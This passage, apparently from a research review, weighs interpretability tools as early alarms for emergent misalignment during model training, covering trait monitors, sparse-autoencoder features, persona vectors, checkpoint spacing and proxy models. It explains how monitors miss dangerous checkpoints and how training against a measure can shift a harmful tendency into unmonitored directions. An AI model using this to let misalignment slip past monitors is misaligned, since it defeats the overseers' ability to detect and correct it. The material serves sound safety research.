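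The OpenAI group proposes using sparse autoencoders to build an "early warning system" for unexpected misalignment. They acknowledge that their own case was easy: they already knew what the bad behaviour was, a model could grade it reliably, and they compared one model before and after a short, narrow fine-tuning run. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports that Minder and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that training on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training. In a normal run, a harmful feature would be one of a great many that change.

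### What an alarm on a frontier model would require

These methods require someone to know in advance what to look for. The trait monitor depends on earlier examples of harmful training. When the researchers calibrated it without the three datasets of harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out extreme sports, the only remaining dataset that had made every model misaligned, it missed 68%. A mechanistic alarm like Howe's requires even more prior knowledge.

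Proponents can reply that automated interpretability reduces this need. Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much their activity increased on the fine-tuning data, without using the misalignment test. The toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were among the top 100 of 2.1 million features, and a language model helped interpret the features. Reading 100 descriptions is feasible. However, Wang and colleagues haven't shown that this approach can identify which features cause harm if nobody knows the behaviour in advance. Barez and colleagues also warn that features drift during training, which can produce false positives when researchers compare two checkpoints. Over a long pretraining run, the list of changed features would probably be much longer and harder to interpret.

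Checkpoints also have to be close enough together to catch the change. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment from a fine-tuned GPT-4o in 35 steps, so a large change in behaviour can happen between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. When the trait-monitor researchers trained all of a model's weights instead of an adapter, the activations had finished moving by the first checkpoint, at step 10. Storing more copies of a frontier model is expensive, but a developer can compute a measure that takes little compute at every step and keep only the result.

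Small proxy models could help with calibration. Biderman and colleagues (2023), whose work Barez and colleagues discuss, used smaller models and early checkpoints of the same run to forecast which passages a large model would memorise. The fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues and the induction-head formula of Aoyama and colleagues also use cheaper models to forecast more expensive ones. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) support this approach with their finding that abilities usually emerge at similar stages in runs with different random seeds. Some runs differed substantially, however, and a developer who trains only one frontier model can't know in advance whether it will do the same.

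The trait monitor did not transfer reliably between models. Calibrated on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it worked well on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, but missed every dangerous checkpoint on Qwen2.5-14B. After the researchers recalibrated it on Qwen2.5-14B's own fine-tuning runs, it missed 16.4% of the dangerous checkpoints. They could recalibrate it because deliberately making the model misaligned many times was inexpensive. Repeating a frontier model's pretraining that many times would be too expensive.

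Negative runs are somewhat more feasible. Barez and colleagues describe Deep Ignorance, a project in which O'Brien and colleagues (2026) removed text related to biological hazards from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models didn't acquire the targeted knowledge. A developer could use such a model as a negative run, since an alarm for that knowledge should not go off at any point in its training. This would extend Howe's library of blocked runs to models hundreds of times larger than most used to study progress measures, though each one would still require a full training run.

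### When training works against the measure

A measure can become less useful for monitoring a model if developers also use it to train the model. Suppose a harmful tendency has strength *a* + *b*, where *a* lies along a direction that the monitor measures and *b* lies along one that it doesn't. If developers add a penalty for *a* to the loss, training can remove the tendency, or it can lower *a* and raise *b* by the same amount. The monitor shows the same improvement in both cases.

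Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Barez and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2025) used them to monitor changes during fine-tuning and to steer the model so that it would not acquire an unwanted trait. Steering can be worthwhile, but it makes a low reading along the steered direction weaker evidence that the trait is absent. A developer could also check for the trait with a second measure that plays no part in training.

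Discarding runs that set off an alarm is less risky than penalising the measure, but it has a similar limit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs acquire a harmful trait, and an alarm detects 90 of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the developer keeps only the runs that set off no alarm, 865 remain, and 10 of them have the trait. The rate falls from 10% to about 1%, but the alarm can't help find those 10.

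Nadaf's experiments offer some early evidence on how readily a model would develop another route. He removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. So the tendency didn't move elsewhere in the model during that run. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. A longer run with more varied data would also give training more opportunity to get around the block.
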